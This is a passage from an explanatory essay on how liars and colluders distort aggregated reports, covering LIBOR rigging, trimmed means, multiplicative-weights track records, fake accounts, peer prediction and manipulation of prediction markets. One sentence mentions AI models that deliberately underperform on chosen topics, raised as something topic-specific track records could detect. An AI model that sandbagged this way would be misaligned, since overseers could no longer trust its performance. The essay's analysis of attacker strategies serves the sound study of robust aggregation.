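| 5 | 4.06 | 2.88 | 13.50 | 2.00 |

The rule discards only the four highest and four lowest submissions. If five banks lie in the same direction, the fifth lie counts toward the average, so together they can move the rate as far as they like.

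### What the regulators found

The Financial Services Authority counted at least 173 requests from Barclays traders for particular dollar LIBOR submissions between January 2005 and May 2009, and at least 58 for Euribor. The traders sent these requests to the colleagues who made the bank's submissions. In March 2006, a submitter wrote, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% instead of 4.91%. Some traders understood how trimming worked and asked for a submission extreme enough for Barclays to be "kicked out" of the average.

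The regulator compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14% went against it, and the rest were unclear. Some would have matched by chance, but one submitter admitted adjusting the figures by one or two basis points to comply.

Barclays traders also coordinated with traders at other banks. Between February 2006 and October 2007, they made at least 63 requests to them, 56 of which were about Euribor. In October 2006, one trader asked for high submissions from Barclays and contacted traders at three other panel banks about submissions for the same day. They may have focused on Euribor because its panel was so large that one bank alone had little effect on the rate.

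These findings prove that people tried to move the rates, but not how far they succeeded. Britain's Financial Services Authority wrote of a "risk" that the published rates would be manipulated, and *Release Number 6289-12*, from the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, described attempted manipulation and false reports. Barclays paid the British regulator £59.5 million. Pascall's *Tail Wagging the Dog* reports that the European Commission reached a €1.7 billion settlement with eight institutions in 2013 over an alleged cartel.

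The investigators found a second motive. Submissions were public, so a bank that admitted to paying a high rate looked as if it was in trouble. After the press questioned in September 2007 whether Barclays was short of cash, managers told the submitters to go lower. Youle quotes a US regulatory order about a discussion that November. The submitters thought 5.50% was right for one rate but settled on 5.30% to match another bank. A Barclays manager complained to the bankers' association that the whole panel's submissions were too low because no bank wanted to stand out.

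### How far could a few banks move it?

Eisl and colleagues took every day's submissions from January 2005 to June 2012, raised the lowest one, two or three to match the highest, and recalculated the three-month rates. The table gives the average change in basis points. The Australian dollar panel had seven or eight banks.

| Banks lying | Rule | Australian dollar LIBOR | US dollar LIBOR | Euribor |
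|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain mean | 1.46 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 1 | Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 1 | Median | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 3 | Plain mean | 3.28 | 1.88 | 0.97 |
| 3 | Trimmed mean | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | Median | 3.82 | 1.14 | 0.27 |

The median does best on the two larger panels. It does worst when three banks on the Australian panel lie, because they make up almost half of it.

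A trimmed mean protects well when honest members agree. On January 2, 2007, 15 of the 16 dollar banks submitted 5.36% and the other submitted a rate half a basis point lower, so even three liars could not have moved the rate. During the crisis, when borrowing costs were most uncertain, the submissions spread out and the protection weakened. The average effect of three banks on dollar LIBOR rose from 0.16 basis points before July 2007 to 2.15 afterwards.

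These figures measure only what banks could have done. They depend on the assumption that the other banks don't react, and they start from the actual submissions, even if some of those were already false.

### How far did they move it?

To estimate the distortion, Youle modeled the panel as a game in which each bank weighs its profit from moving the rate against the risk of misreporting. A bank's influence on the rate varies from day to day, and is greatest when its submission is likely to fall among the middle eight. Youle inferred that a bank profited from a low rate if it submitted lower figures on days when it had more influence and market measures of its borrowing costs didn't explain the difference. Of the 11 banks with enough data, seven seemed to want a lower rate and four a higher one. Youle found that LIBOR was largely accurate before the crisis but almost eight basis points too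 low by late 2009.

Bonaldi used only the banks' submissions and accounted for their wish to look creditworthy. His lower bounds on how far dollar LIBOR was understated averaged 0.6 basis points in the two years before September 2007, about 2 in the following year, 22 in the months after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and 7 or 8 in 2009 and 2010.

The estimates for late 2008 differ mainly because they measure different things. Youle deliberately left out distortion caused by banks' concern for their reputations. When Bonaldi removed that motive from his own model, the estimated distortion ranged from 8 basis points downward to 4 upward, which is broadly in line with Youle's results. Simple comparisons with other borrowing rates give much larger gaps, up to about 200 basis points after Lehman's collapse, but the crisis disrupted those markets too.

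The two estimates for 2009 are about the same size, but Youle attributes the gap to trading positions and Bonaldi attributes it mostly to reputation. Bonaldi's main model assumes that all the banks had the same average borrowing costs, so a bank that could borrow cheaply looks like one that is lying to seem strong. When he dropped this assumption, he had to use an outside measure of borrowing costs. For 2009, one measure implied that reputation lowered the typical submission by 29 basis points and another implied almost no effect, so it is unclear which motive mattered more that year.

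A gap of 22 basis points is about ten times what three banks could typically cause during the crisis, so most of the panel must have submitted rates that were too low. If all 16 banks subtract 20 basis points, the trimmed mean and the median both fall by exactly 20. Each bank had its own reason to look healthy, so they could have done this without conspiring.

The best remedy depends on why banks misreport. Youle simulated the third quarter of 2009 with banks that adapt to the rule in force. Trading positions distorted the rate by 4.7 basis points under a plain mean, 3.0 under the LIBOR rule and 0.0 under the median. The median did well partly because banks could not predict exactly where it would fall, though he warns that it can do worse under other conditions. But a bank that lies to look creditworthy benefits from its own published number, whatever the average is. In Bonaldi's simulation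 of late 2008, removing the reputation motive cut the distortion from 21 basis points to 1, and making misreporting ten times as costly cut it to 2 basis points.

Experience also suggests that penalties deter manipulation. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* (Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, 2019) examines banks' submissions from 2001 to 2012. It reports signs of manipulation that were stronger at the banks regulators later punished. These signs disappeared at every bank after investigations began in 2010, while the rate was still a trimmed mean of the banks' own estimates.

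### Should the reports be anonymous?

If publishing each bank's submission encouraged lying, hiding the names might reduce it. Figure skating, which also discards extreme marks, stopped revealing which judge had given which mark after vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics. This made it harder for judges who traded votes to check that their partners had kept the bargain, but it also prevented outsiders from checking the judges.

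In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz measured how much skaters gained from having a judge from their own country on the panel. This measure includes both the judge's own bias and any votes the judge obtained from others. The advantage rose slightly after the reform. The comparison covers 16 competitions before the reform and 23 after, according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*. The governing body changed several rules at once, so anonymity may not have caused the increase, but it did not remove the bias. Zitzewitz recommends publishing each judge's scores again.

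Anonymity makes more sense when a report reveals something embarrassing about the person who makes it, as a LIBOR submission did, but when the main danger is a hidden stake in the result, outsiders need names to spot a pattern. LIBOR's administrators compromised in April 2013 by publishing individual submissions after three months. A forecasting panel could similarly keep individual forecasts secret until the event is decided and then publish them with names. Colluders could still check on each other eventually, but outsiders could also look for suspicious patterns.

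Changing the question can also help. LIBOR asked each bank about its own borrowing costs, while Euribor asked about a hypothetical sound bank, so a high answer reflected less badly on the bank that gave it. Eisl and colleagues point out that the Euribor question also makes it easier to enlarge the panel, because adding weaker banks doesn't change what the panel is estimating.

### What replaced LIBOR

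In March 2021, British regulators announced that dollar LIBOR would end on June 30, 2023. Its American replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which is based on a large volume of actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds. Banks don't submit estimates for it, and people can infer little about any one bank's health from the rate because the loans are secured.

Euribor survived in a modified form. As of 2023, 18 banks contributed averages of their actual transactions instead of opinions, and the published rate was still a trimmed mean. The University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) describes research concluding that groups of banks could still collude on such rates after the reforms. A bank with enough at stake can also push up the average by borrowing at an artificially high rate, but it has to pay that rate on a real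 loan, whereas a false LIBOR submission cost nothing unless somebody caught it.

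## Can past accuracy, or the other forecasts, show who is lying?

Outsiders could seldom check a LIBOR submission, but anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known. An organizer can then give more influence to forecasters who have been accurate, which is called track-record weighting. This works well against forecasters who always lie, but badly against someone who forecasts honestly until people trust her and then lies. It also can't be used until some questions have resolved.

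### Multiplicative weights

The standard way to weight forecasters by their records is the multiplicative weights rule. In its simplest form, forecasters answer yes or no:

1. Every forecaster starts with a weight of 1.
2. The combined forecast is the share of the total weight that says yes.
3. After the outcome, the organizer multiplies the weight of everyone who was wrong by a factor β between 0 and 1. The others keep their weights.
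4. The next question uses the new weights.

The rule has a guarantee that doesn't depend on who is honest. On each question, the combined forecast's absolute error x is the share of the weight that was on the wrong answer, so step 3 multiplies the total weight by 1 − (1 − β)x. If these errors add up to L, the total weight of K forecasters falls from K to at most K × exp(−(1 − β)L). But it can't be less than β^m, the weight of the best forecaster if she made m mistakes. Together these give

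L ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln K) / (1 − β).

With ten forecasters, the rule's expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 4.6 if each mistake halves a forecaster's weight, and at most 1.12m + 11.5 if each mistake multiplies the weight by 0.8, where m is the number of mistakes the best forecaster makes. This limit holds even if nine of the ten are lying, because the rule needs only one good forecaster. A median or trimmed mean gives no protection in that situation.

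However, the guarantee covers only the total error over all the questions, so the combined forecast can still be bad on any particular one. An error about a hurricane counts the same as an equal error about a football match. The guarantee is also relative to the record of the best forecaster, who may be the liar.

### The patient liar

Suppose ten people answer 20 questions. One is right every time, and the other nine make six mistakes each. On question 21, the one that matters, the nine correctly say yes, and the person with the perfect record lies and says no.

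| Factor β | Liar's share of the weight after 20 questions | Combined forecast on question 21 | Liar's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 10% | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 0.83 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.12 | 78% |

If each mistake halves a forecaster's weight, each honest forecaster's weight has fallen to 1/64 by question 21. The nine of them have a total weight of 0.14, compared with the liar's 1. Each lie halves her weight too, but even if the honest forecasters make no more mistakes, she can put the combined forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 three times in a row. The guarantee still holds, because after question 21 she is still the best forecaster, having made one mistake while the others have made six each.

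A milder factor only delays the problem. At the same error rates, the liar has more than half the weight after about 13 questions if β is 0.5, or about 33 if β is 0.8. From then on she also controls a weighted median. The organizer can cap each member's weight, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub did at 30%. With that cap, the forecast on question 21 would be 0.70 even with β at 0.5. But the cap applies to accounts, so someone with several accounts can get around it.

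An honest forecaster who is right 70% of the time gets 20 answers in a row right only about once in 1,250 attempts. A liar who has inside information or can choose easy questions can build a perfect record more easily, so organizers should compare people only on questions they have all answered. Prediction markets have a similar weakness, since a trader's wealth works much like a weight on their forecast.

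### A liar's best plan

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a liar who wants to do as much total damage as possible. Two forecasters start with equal weights. The honest one is right with probability μ, and the liar knows every outcome in advance.

If the liar has to commit to all her answers before the first question, lying every time is nearly optimal for her when there are many questions, but it does limited damage. With β = 0.5, her share of the weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, one step each time the honest forecaster is right. When both forecasters are wrong, the combined forecast is completely wrong, but so is the honest forecaster's. Over any number of questions, the liar adds at most 1.26 to the total error the organizer would have had by listening only to the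 honest forecaster.

Etesami and colleagues conclude that the rule isn't robust, because a naive liar does almost as much damage as a clever one. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, read the same result more favorably, because in the long run the average error is 1 − μ, the same as if the organizer had listened only to the honest forecaster. Their reading is better for a panel that answers a thousand equally important questions, but an extra error of 1.26 is serious for a panel that answers five.

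A liar who can see her weight and adapt to it does lasting damage. Bayraktar and colleagues describe a simple plan for her, illustrated here with β = 0.5. She lies whenever her share of the weight is 1/2. When the honest forecaster is right and she is wrong, her share falls to 1/3. She then tells the truth until the honest forecaster makes a mistake, which returns her share to 1/2. Compared with listening only to the honest forecaster, each cycle has one lie that adds 1/2 to the total error and one true answer that removes 1/3, for a net increase of 1/6. If the honest forecaster is right 70% of the time, the average error rises from 0.30 to 0.335. With β = 0.8 it rises only to 0.312, because the liar's two shares are closer together. No plan can raise the average error above 1 − μ² in the long run, which is 0.51 for μ = 0.7.

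The best adaptive plan is more complicated, but a computer can find it quickly. The liar's weight depends only on how often each forecaster has been right when the other was wrong, so the number of possible weights grows slowly as questions are added. Etesami and colleagues show that the computing time grows only with the cube of the number of questions. They also show that a liar who knows nothing about the outcomes can do no better than toss a coin.

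Bayraktar and colleagues prove that the organizer can bring the long-run average back to 1 − μ by making penalties milder over time. Their version multiplies the weight of whoever is wrong on question t by exp(−√(8 ln 2 / t)). This factor is 0.59 on the 20th question, 0.79 on the 100th and 0.98 on the 10,000th, so the liar gains less and less from her cycle. With two forecasters, the total error exceeds the better forecaster's by at most about 12 over 100 questions and 118 over 10,000. Late in the series, however, the rule is slow to demote a trusted forecaster who starts lying.

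Several liars can also coordinate. *Beating the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Aggarwal, Castellanos Joo and Gupta, 2017) describes an attacker who controls a tenth of the experts and has some of them answer correctly to preserve their weight while the rest lie. In a simulation with 1,000 experts, the attacker's total weight rose for about 11 rounds before it began to fall. The honest experts in that simulation were only guessing, which made the attack easier.

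### New accounts

An attacker with many accounts doesn't need a good record if new accounts get full weight. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, propose an "influence limiter" for websites that recommend films or articles. The site records how much each rating immediately improved or worsened its prediction. It then limits each account's influence so that its next rating can do no more harm than the total good the account has done so far, plus a small allowance. If the allowance is c/n, an attacker with n fake accounts can do net damage of at most c.

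As an example with forecasts, suppose c is 0.5 Brier points and n is 100, so each new account has an allowance of 0.005. The panel forecasts 0.75 and a new account forecasts 0. The limiter lets the account lower the panel's forecast only to 0.740, since that would worsen the Brier score by 0.005 if the event happened. If the event doesn't happen, the account has improved the score by 0.015 and has more influence next time. After four such successes, it could lower a forecast of 0.75 to 0.19.

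Under the limiter, an account gets no credit for copying the panel, whereas under multiplicative weights it could build a good record that way. But the limiter offers little protection against a patient liar when some questions matter more than others. She can use all her credit on one question, and a gain of 0.5 Brier points on football matches doesn't make up for a loss of 0.5 on a hurricane. The limiter also doesn't account for indirect harm, such as an early false rating that misleads later raters.

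To get this protection, the site has to ignore some of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c, and that no equally robust rule can avoid a loss of that order. Some loss is unavoidable because a well-informed newcomer looks like a lucky guesser. If 1,000 accounts answer ten yes/no questions by tossing coins, about one will get all ten right. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a rule that limits the damage has to ignore everybody.

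According to the summary of *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman proved that fake accounts can defeat any reputation system that treats all identities symmetrically, but not some asymmetric systems. An organizer who personally knows a few members can compute everyone else's reputation starting from them. She can also make identities harder to obtain, for example by requiring people to appear in person.

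### Honest forecasters who want influence

Weighting can also give honest people a reason to misreport. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, consider experts who care about their reputations. Suppose the organizer multiplies each expert's weight by 1 minus a fixed multiple of her Brier score. An expert who wants the highest weight should report what she believes. But if she wants the largest share of the total weight, she also has to consider the other experts' weights.

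For example, suppose two experts have equal weights, the multiple is 1, and one expert has given the event a probability of 1. If the event doesn't happen, that expert's weight falls to zero, and the other expert gets all the weight unless she also said 1. Her report therefore affects her share only if the event happens, so she should say 0.99 even if she believes 0.5. Milder penalties give her much less reason to exaggerate. If the multiple is 0.5, her best report is about 0.51.

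An update that Mortazavi and colleagues credit to Freeman and colleagues removes the temptation:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (her Brier score − the panel's weighted average Brier score)).

The shares always add up to 1. A forecaster can't control the others' scores, so she maximizes her expected share by minimizing her own expected Brier score, which means reporting honestly. The regret grows with √T over T questions, the same order as for ordinary multiplicative weights when experts are honest.

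Requiring truthfulness increases regret more if the organizer can consult only one expert per question. Mortazavi and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of Freeman's rule for that situation grows with T^(2/3), where T is the number of questions. Ignoring constants, that is 100 instead of 32 for 1,000 questions. It is still unknown whether another truthful rule does better. None of these rules deters the patient liar, because they assume that experts care only about their share on the next question.

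### How well do records predict accuracy?

A forecaster's accuracy, taken alone, is a poor guide when everyone does well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead measure each person's contribution, which is how much worse the crowd's score would have been without her, averaged over the questions she answered. They drop everyone whose contribution is zero or negative and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

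The scores run from 0 to 100, and someone who always says 0.5 gets 75. In the panel of ten with two liars who say 0.01, the mean of 0.602 scores 84.2 if the event happens. Without one of the liars it would score 89.0, so her contribution is −4.8. The honest member who says 0.90 contributes +2.7, but she would contribute only +1.1 if the panel had no liars. An attacker could exploit this by having some accounts give terrible forecasts so that her other accounts look more valuable.

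Budescu and Chen found that contribution weights beat both equal weights and weights based on absolute scores. Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues, in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, report the following scores for four of the tournament's groups:

| Group | Equal weights | Weights from past scores | Contribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, untrained individuals | 88.0 | 90.7 | 94.1 |
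| 2012–13, trained teams | 93.1 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| 2013–14, untrained individuals | 89.8 | 91.8 | 93.7 |
| 2013–14, teams with coaches | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

The advantage over equal weights was much smaller in the second year, especially for teams. Based on 50 simulation runs, the same slides describe the method as robust to dishonest forecasters. It should withstand people who always lie, because their contributions soon become negative and their weights fall to zero. But someone who forecasts honestly at first can build up a positive contribution, so she will still have weight when she starts to lie.

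A forecaster's past accuracy predicts her overall accuracy much better than it predicts the accuracy of a single forecast. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, followed 990 forecasters from one season of the Good Judgment Project to the next. A person's accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with her overall accuracy in the next, but only 0.13 with the accuracy of her individual forecasts. Part of the difference arises because chance affects individual forecasts, and averaging over many questions largely removes its effect. The 0.70 also partly reflects participation, because the measure gives more credit to people who answer more questions.

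A correlation of 0.13 means that past accuracy explains less than 2% of the variation between forecasts. It can still improve a combined forecast, where small advantages add up. Karvetski and colleagues took the first 30 forecasts on each question and kept only the 10 or 20 from people with the best records. This was one of the most effective ways to select forecasts, though it was harder to improve on a median than on a mean. But past accuracy is weak evidence about whether a particular forecast is a lie.

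They also had a language model look for 60 patterns in forecasters' written explanations, such as the use of statistics or extreme confidence. The resulting score had a correlation of 0.16 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, slightly higher than the correlation for past accuracy, and it can be used without a track record. It was better at identifying poor forecasts than excellent ones. But the tournament rewarded accuracy, so these results don't show that the method can catch liars, who may write careful explanations for false numbers.

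### Few questions and unequal stakes

Most forecasters have short records. Budescu and Chen's 1,233 judges answered only about ten questions each on average, and just 420 answered ten or more. Someone who answers ten yes/no questions by tossing a coin has about a 1 in 18 chance of getting at least eight right. If one forecaster is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and their errors are independent, it takes about 150 questions for the expected gap between their records to reach twice its standard error. Questions about the distant future are even harder to use, because a panel may finish its work before any of them resolve.

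Keeping a separate accuracy record for each topic would help against a forecaster who is reliable on every topic but one. The same applies to AI models that underperform on chosen topics. But track records are already short, and dividing them by topic leaves even fewer forecasts in each.

If some questions matter more than others, the organizer can increase the penalty for mistakes on the important ones, but this reduces a liar's influence only after she has used it. Concealing which questions matter works better. If one of 100 forecasts will decide a policy and the liar doesn't know which, lying on ten of them gives her only a 10% chance of lying on the one that matters, and each lie exposed by the outcome reduces the weight given to her later forecasts. However, the importance of some questions, such as a hurricane forecast, is hard to conceal.

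### Questions with known answers

If no outcomes are available yet, an organizer can test people on questions whose answers she already knows. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi analyze data from 530 experts and 580 such questions from the experts' own fields. Weighting the experts by their performance on these questions gave better results than weighting them equally. But Budescu and Chen note that this approach can give a few people too much weight, which is risky if the test questions differ from the real ones.

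A liar who recognizes the test questions answers them honestly, and colluders can warn each other about them. Even hidden tests are unlikely to catch someone who rarely lies. If five of 100 questions are tests, someone who lies on 20 questions at random has a 68% chance of being wrong on at least one test, but someone who lies once has a 5% chance.

### Patterns of agreement

Another method compares people's answers with each other. In *Confident in the Crowd*, Burke and Klein (2021) rate each worker by how often she agrees with the consensus, and they keep updating the rating because a few test questions can't detect later changes in her reliability. In their simulations, where some workers were adversarial and right only about 15% of the time, a plain majority vote was right on 71% of questions, and weighting workers by past agreement raised this to 78%.

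Their probabilistic methods were even more accurate, and can use the answers of persistent liars. Someone who is right 15% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 85% of the time, because the organizer can reverse her answers. A liar who realizes this can tell the truth when it matters, so that the organizer reverses a correct answer. If liars are in the majority, they determine the consensus, and the honest workers look unreliable.

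Agreement rates can reveal accuracy even without a reliable consensus. Suppose yes and no are equally likely, and two honest people, whose mistakes are independent, are right with probabilities a and b. They agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), or 68% if both are right 80% of the time. With three or more people, the organizer can work backward from the agreement rates to each person's accuracy. Colluders who always give the same answers agree 100% of the time, which is too often for people who sometimes make independent mistakes.

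*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses this idea to split workers into two groups. Agreement rates alone can't show which group is honest, because they would be the same if everyone reversed every answer. The organizer therefore has to either assume that most workers are honest or know at least one she can trust. With one trusted worker, the method often still worked when more than half of the others were adversarial.

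In tests, 60 simulated workers labeled subsets of 5,000 items. The method found almost all the colluders who gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the right answer on the rest. It had more trouble with colluders who imitated honest workers' independent mistakes on the items they weren't attacking. When these colluders attacked only a small share of the items, the method put all the workers in one group and detected no colluders.

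That is a problem for forecasting panels, which have far fewer questions. Someone who lies on one question in 100 changes her agreement rate with any other member by at most one percentage point, while chance typically changes it by about five. Honest forecasters may also agree unusually often because they read the same news, so the method could wrongly flag them as colluders.

### Peer prediction

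Peer prediction rewards each person according to how well her answer predicts someone else's. If both people are 80% accurate, an honest person matches another honest person 68% of the time. If she reversed her answers, she would match only 32% of the time. Paying $1 for each match therefore favors honesty, as long as the others are honest.

But everyone could agree to always say yes and collect $1 every time. To prevent this, the organizer can subtract the rate at which two people's answers match on different questions. Always saying yes then earns 1 − 1 = 0, while honest answers earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

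Colluders can still beat this rule by using a code, such as saying yes if the question has an even number of letters and no otherwise. Suppose half the questions have an even number. Colluders then always match each other on the same question and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.50 when paired together. Paired with honest people, they earn nothing on average. Once more than about 26% of a forecaster's possible partners are colluding, she does better by joining them than by being honest. Like proper scores, the rewards also fail to deter a liar with a large enough stake in the decision.

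### Surprisingly popular answers

Matoulkova describes a method by Prelec and colleagues (2017) in which each person answers a yes-or-no question and predicts how many others will say yes. The method chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted. This can help a minority that knows something the majority doesn't, like the panel member who had read the bridge inspection report.

Suppose 60 of 100 people have read only the construction schedule. They say the bridge will open on time and expect 90% of the group to agree. The other 40 have read the inspection report. They say no, but they know many people haven't seen the report, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is 82% yes, but only 60% say yes. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, and the method correctly chooses it.

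The same mechanism can give a lone liar control. Suppose nine honest members of a panel of ten say yes, and each expects 90% of the panel to say yes. The liar says no and predicts that 100% will say yes. Because the actual share of yes answers is 90%, below the average prediction of 91%, the method selects "no" even though nine of the ten members said yes. If the honest members had expected only 80% to say yes, the lone liar would have failed, but two or more colluders could have succeeded by giving the same pair of answers and lowering the actual share further.

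## Do prediction markets correct manipulators in theory and in the laboratory?

In a prediction market, people bet on an event instead of reporting a probability. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents can serve as a forecast of 60%. Someone who thinks the probability is higher expects to profit by buying, which raises the price. A manipulator is a trader who accepts expected losses to move the price, and anyone who recognizes what she is doing can profit by trading against her.

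### An average weighted by money

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, work out how a price combines traders' beliefs. Suppose each trader is cautious and maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. At a price of m, a trader with B dollars who believes the probability is V buys

B(V − m) / (m(1 − m))

contracts, or sells if this number is negative. Purchases have to equal sales, so the price settles at the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their money.

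If each member of the panel of ten has $100, and the two liars trade as if they believed 0.01, the price is 0.602. That is no better than the plain mean, but the liars no longer gain by opening extra accounts, because $100 has the same influence in nine accounts as in one. They also risk losing influence over the next question. If the event happens, each liar has only $1.66 left and together they hold 0.3% of the money, though they hold half of it if the event doesn't happen.

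A new trader with $1,000 who puts the probability at 0.75 can also raise the price to 0.676 by joining. Honest traders would need about $14,600 against the liars' $200 to raise it to 0.74, because cautious traders bet less as the price approaches their own estimate. Traders willing to take more risk could do it with less money.

### What it costs to move a price

Many prediction markets have few traders, so a sponsor may set up an automated market maker that is always willing to buy or sell. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, bases one on the logarithmic score. A trader who moves the price from p to q receives

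b ln(q/p) if the event happens, and b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

A negative amount is a loss. The sponsor chooses b, the liquidity parameter, and a larger b makes the price harder to move.

Suppose b is 1,000, the price is 50%, and a manipulator wants 80%. She has to buy 1,386 contracts, which is b times the change in log-odds, and they cost her $916. If the event happens, they pay $1,386 and she gains $470. Otherwise she loses the whole $916. If 50% was the right forecast, her expected loss is

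0.5 × 916 − 0.5 × 470 = $223.

Small lies are much cheaper than large ones, as they are under the Brier score:

| Price moved from 50% to | Paid up front | Expected loss if 50% was right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $223 | $20 |
| 70% | $511 | $87 |
| 80% | $916 | $223 |
| 90% | $1,609 | $511 |
| 99% | $3,912 | $1,614 |

A trader who still believes the probability is 50% can move the price back there. She risks $470 and expects to gain $223, exactly what the manipulator expects to lose. To keep the price at 80%, the manipulator has to push it up again after each correction. After ten pushes, the manipulator has paid $9,163 and expects to lose $2,231. These trades cost the sponsor nothing extra, because what the sponsor pays depends only on the first and last prices. Starting from 50%, the most the sponsor should expect to pay is $693.

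In an ordinary survey, by contrast, saying 80% instead of 50% costs nothing. Even if the survey pays by a proper score, the other members earn nothing by correcting someone else's lie. The market's advantage comes mostly from letting traders profit from such corrections, since $223 wouldn't deter the ferry operator who wants to keep her contract. Raising b to 10,000 would multiply her costs by ten, but also the sponsor's maximum expected bill and the amount honest traders have to risk.

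The calculation also assumes that other traders have time to correct the price. If the manipulator trades last, nobody can reverse her effect on the price before the decision maker reads it. A further assumption is that she can't affect the outcome. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyzes contracts that depend on another market's price, where a trader can profit by pushing that price past the level that decides the contract.

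### How manipulation could improve accuracy

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate. They adapt Kyle's standard model of insider trading, in which informed traders hide among people who trade for other reasons. Their manipulator cares about profit but also wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know. Her penalty for missing the target grows with the square of the distance between it and the price.

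Other traders know on average what price a manipulator is aiming for, so they can allow for it. If they expect the manipulator to want a price that is too high, they treat some of the buying as manipulation and sell more. The average target therefore has no effect on prices. Uncertainty about the target does affect them, because it makes informed trading more profitable and gives people a reason to become informed.

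The next table illustrates this with a simple version of Kyle's model in which the manipulator's random orders double the standard deviation of uninformed trading. Accuracy here is the share of the original squared error that the price removes.

| Informed traders | Accuracy | Profit each, no manipulator | Profit each, with manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $50 | $100 |
| 2 | 67% | $24 | $47 |
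| 3 | 75% | $14 | $29 |
| 4 | 80% | $10 | $20 |
| 5 | 83% | $7 | $15 |

For a given number of informed traders, the random orders don't make the price less accurate, because informed traders respond by trading more. If becoming informed costs $18, for example, the manipulator's presence raises the number of traders who find it worthwhile from two to four. This increases the share of the error that the price removes from 67% to 80%.

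This mechanism needs traders who have enough money to bet against the manipulator, can get good information, and know that manipulation is possible. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, object that the model also assumes everyone knows the target's average and variance. They add that the model's results concern average accuracy and don't apply to automated market makers like Hanson's.

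*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, concedes that the theory is not an absolute guarantee. It distinguishes the effect of a particular trade from the effect of people knowing that manipulators might be present. A manipulator who buys more than others expect raises the price that day. The post treats manipulators as harmless noise on the assumption that their trades are unrelated to the true value. That assumption fails if a manipulator knows the truth and wants to hide it.

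### Suspicion also affects honest traders

Huang and Shoham study a manipulator who wants the highest possible price and doesn't care about losses. She trades first, and an honest trader follows. If he knows about her, he ignores her trade. If he has no idea she exists, she pretends to have the strongest possible evidence and he believes her. If he suspects her, she sometimes pretends to have slightly weaker evidence, because the strongest claims attract the most suspicion.

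For example, suppose the price starts at 50%, and a fifth of honest first traders have evidence that justifies 90%. Of every 100 first traders, 10 are manipulators who always move the price to 90%, and 18 of the 90 honest traders also move it there. A second trader with no evidence of his own sees the price at 90%, concludes that there is a 10 in 28 chance of a lie, and moves the price to 76%.

The manipulators have raised the price by 26 points, and the price for the 18 honest traders with strong evidence is 14 points too low. These errors cancel exactly across all 100 cases, so the average price is unbiased, as in Hanson and Oprea's model, but individual prices are less accurate than they would be without manipulators. The market has the same problem as the city with its lone dissenter, because a large bet looks the same whether or not the bettor has read an inspection report.

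Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far anyone can move the price in one round. Honest traders stop when the price reflects their evidence, while a manipulator who claims the strongest evidence usually keeps trading after everyone else has finished. The organizer can then close the market and ignore the remaining trades. In their simulations, this limit often produced a more accurate price when the honest traders were unaware of the manipulator.

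### Experiments in which manipulation mostly failed

In an experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), people traded an asset with three possible values. The experimenters ruled out one wrong value for half of the traders and the other wrong value for the rest, so together the traders had enough information to identify the right one. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that the manipulation was ineffective because the other traders knew its direction and allowed for it. The traders with the bonus bid more, but prices were as accurate as before.

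Deck and colleagues also describe an experiment by Oprea and others (2007) that added observers, who watched the trading and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a target value that the experimenters chose at random. They tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate. In both experiments the manipulators kept their own trading profits and losses, so each had a reason to let the others pay for the manipulation.

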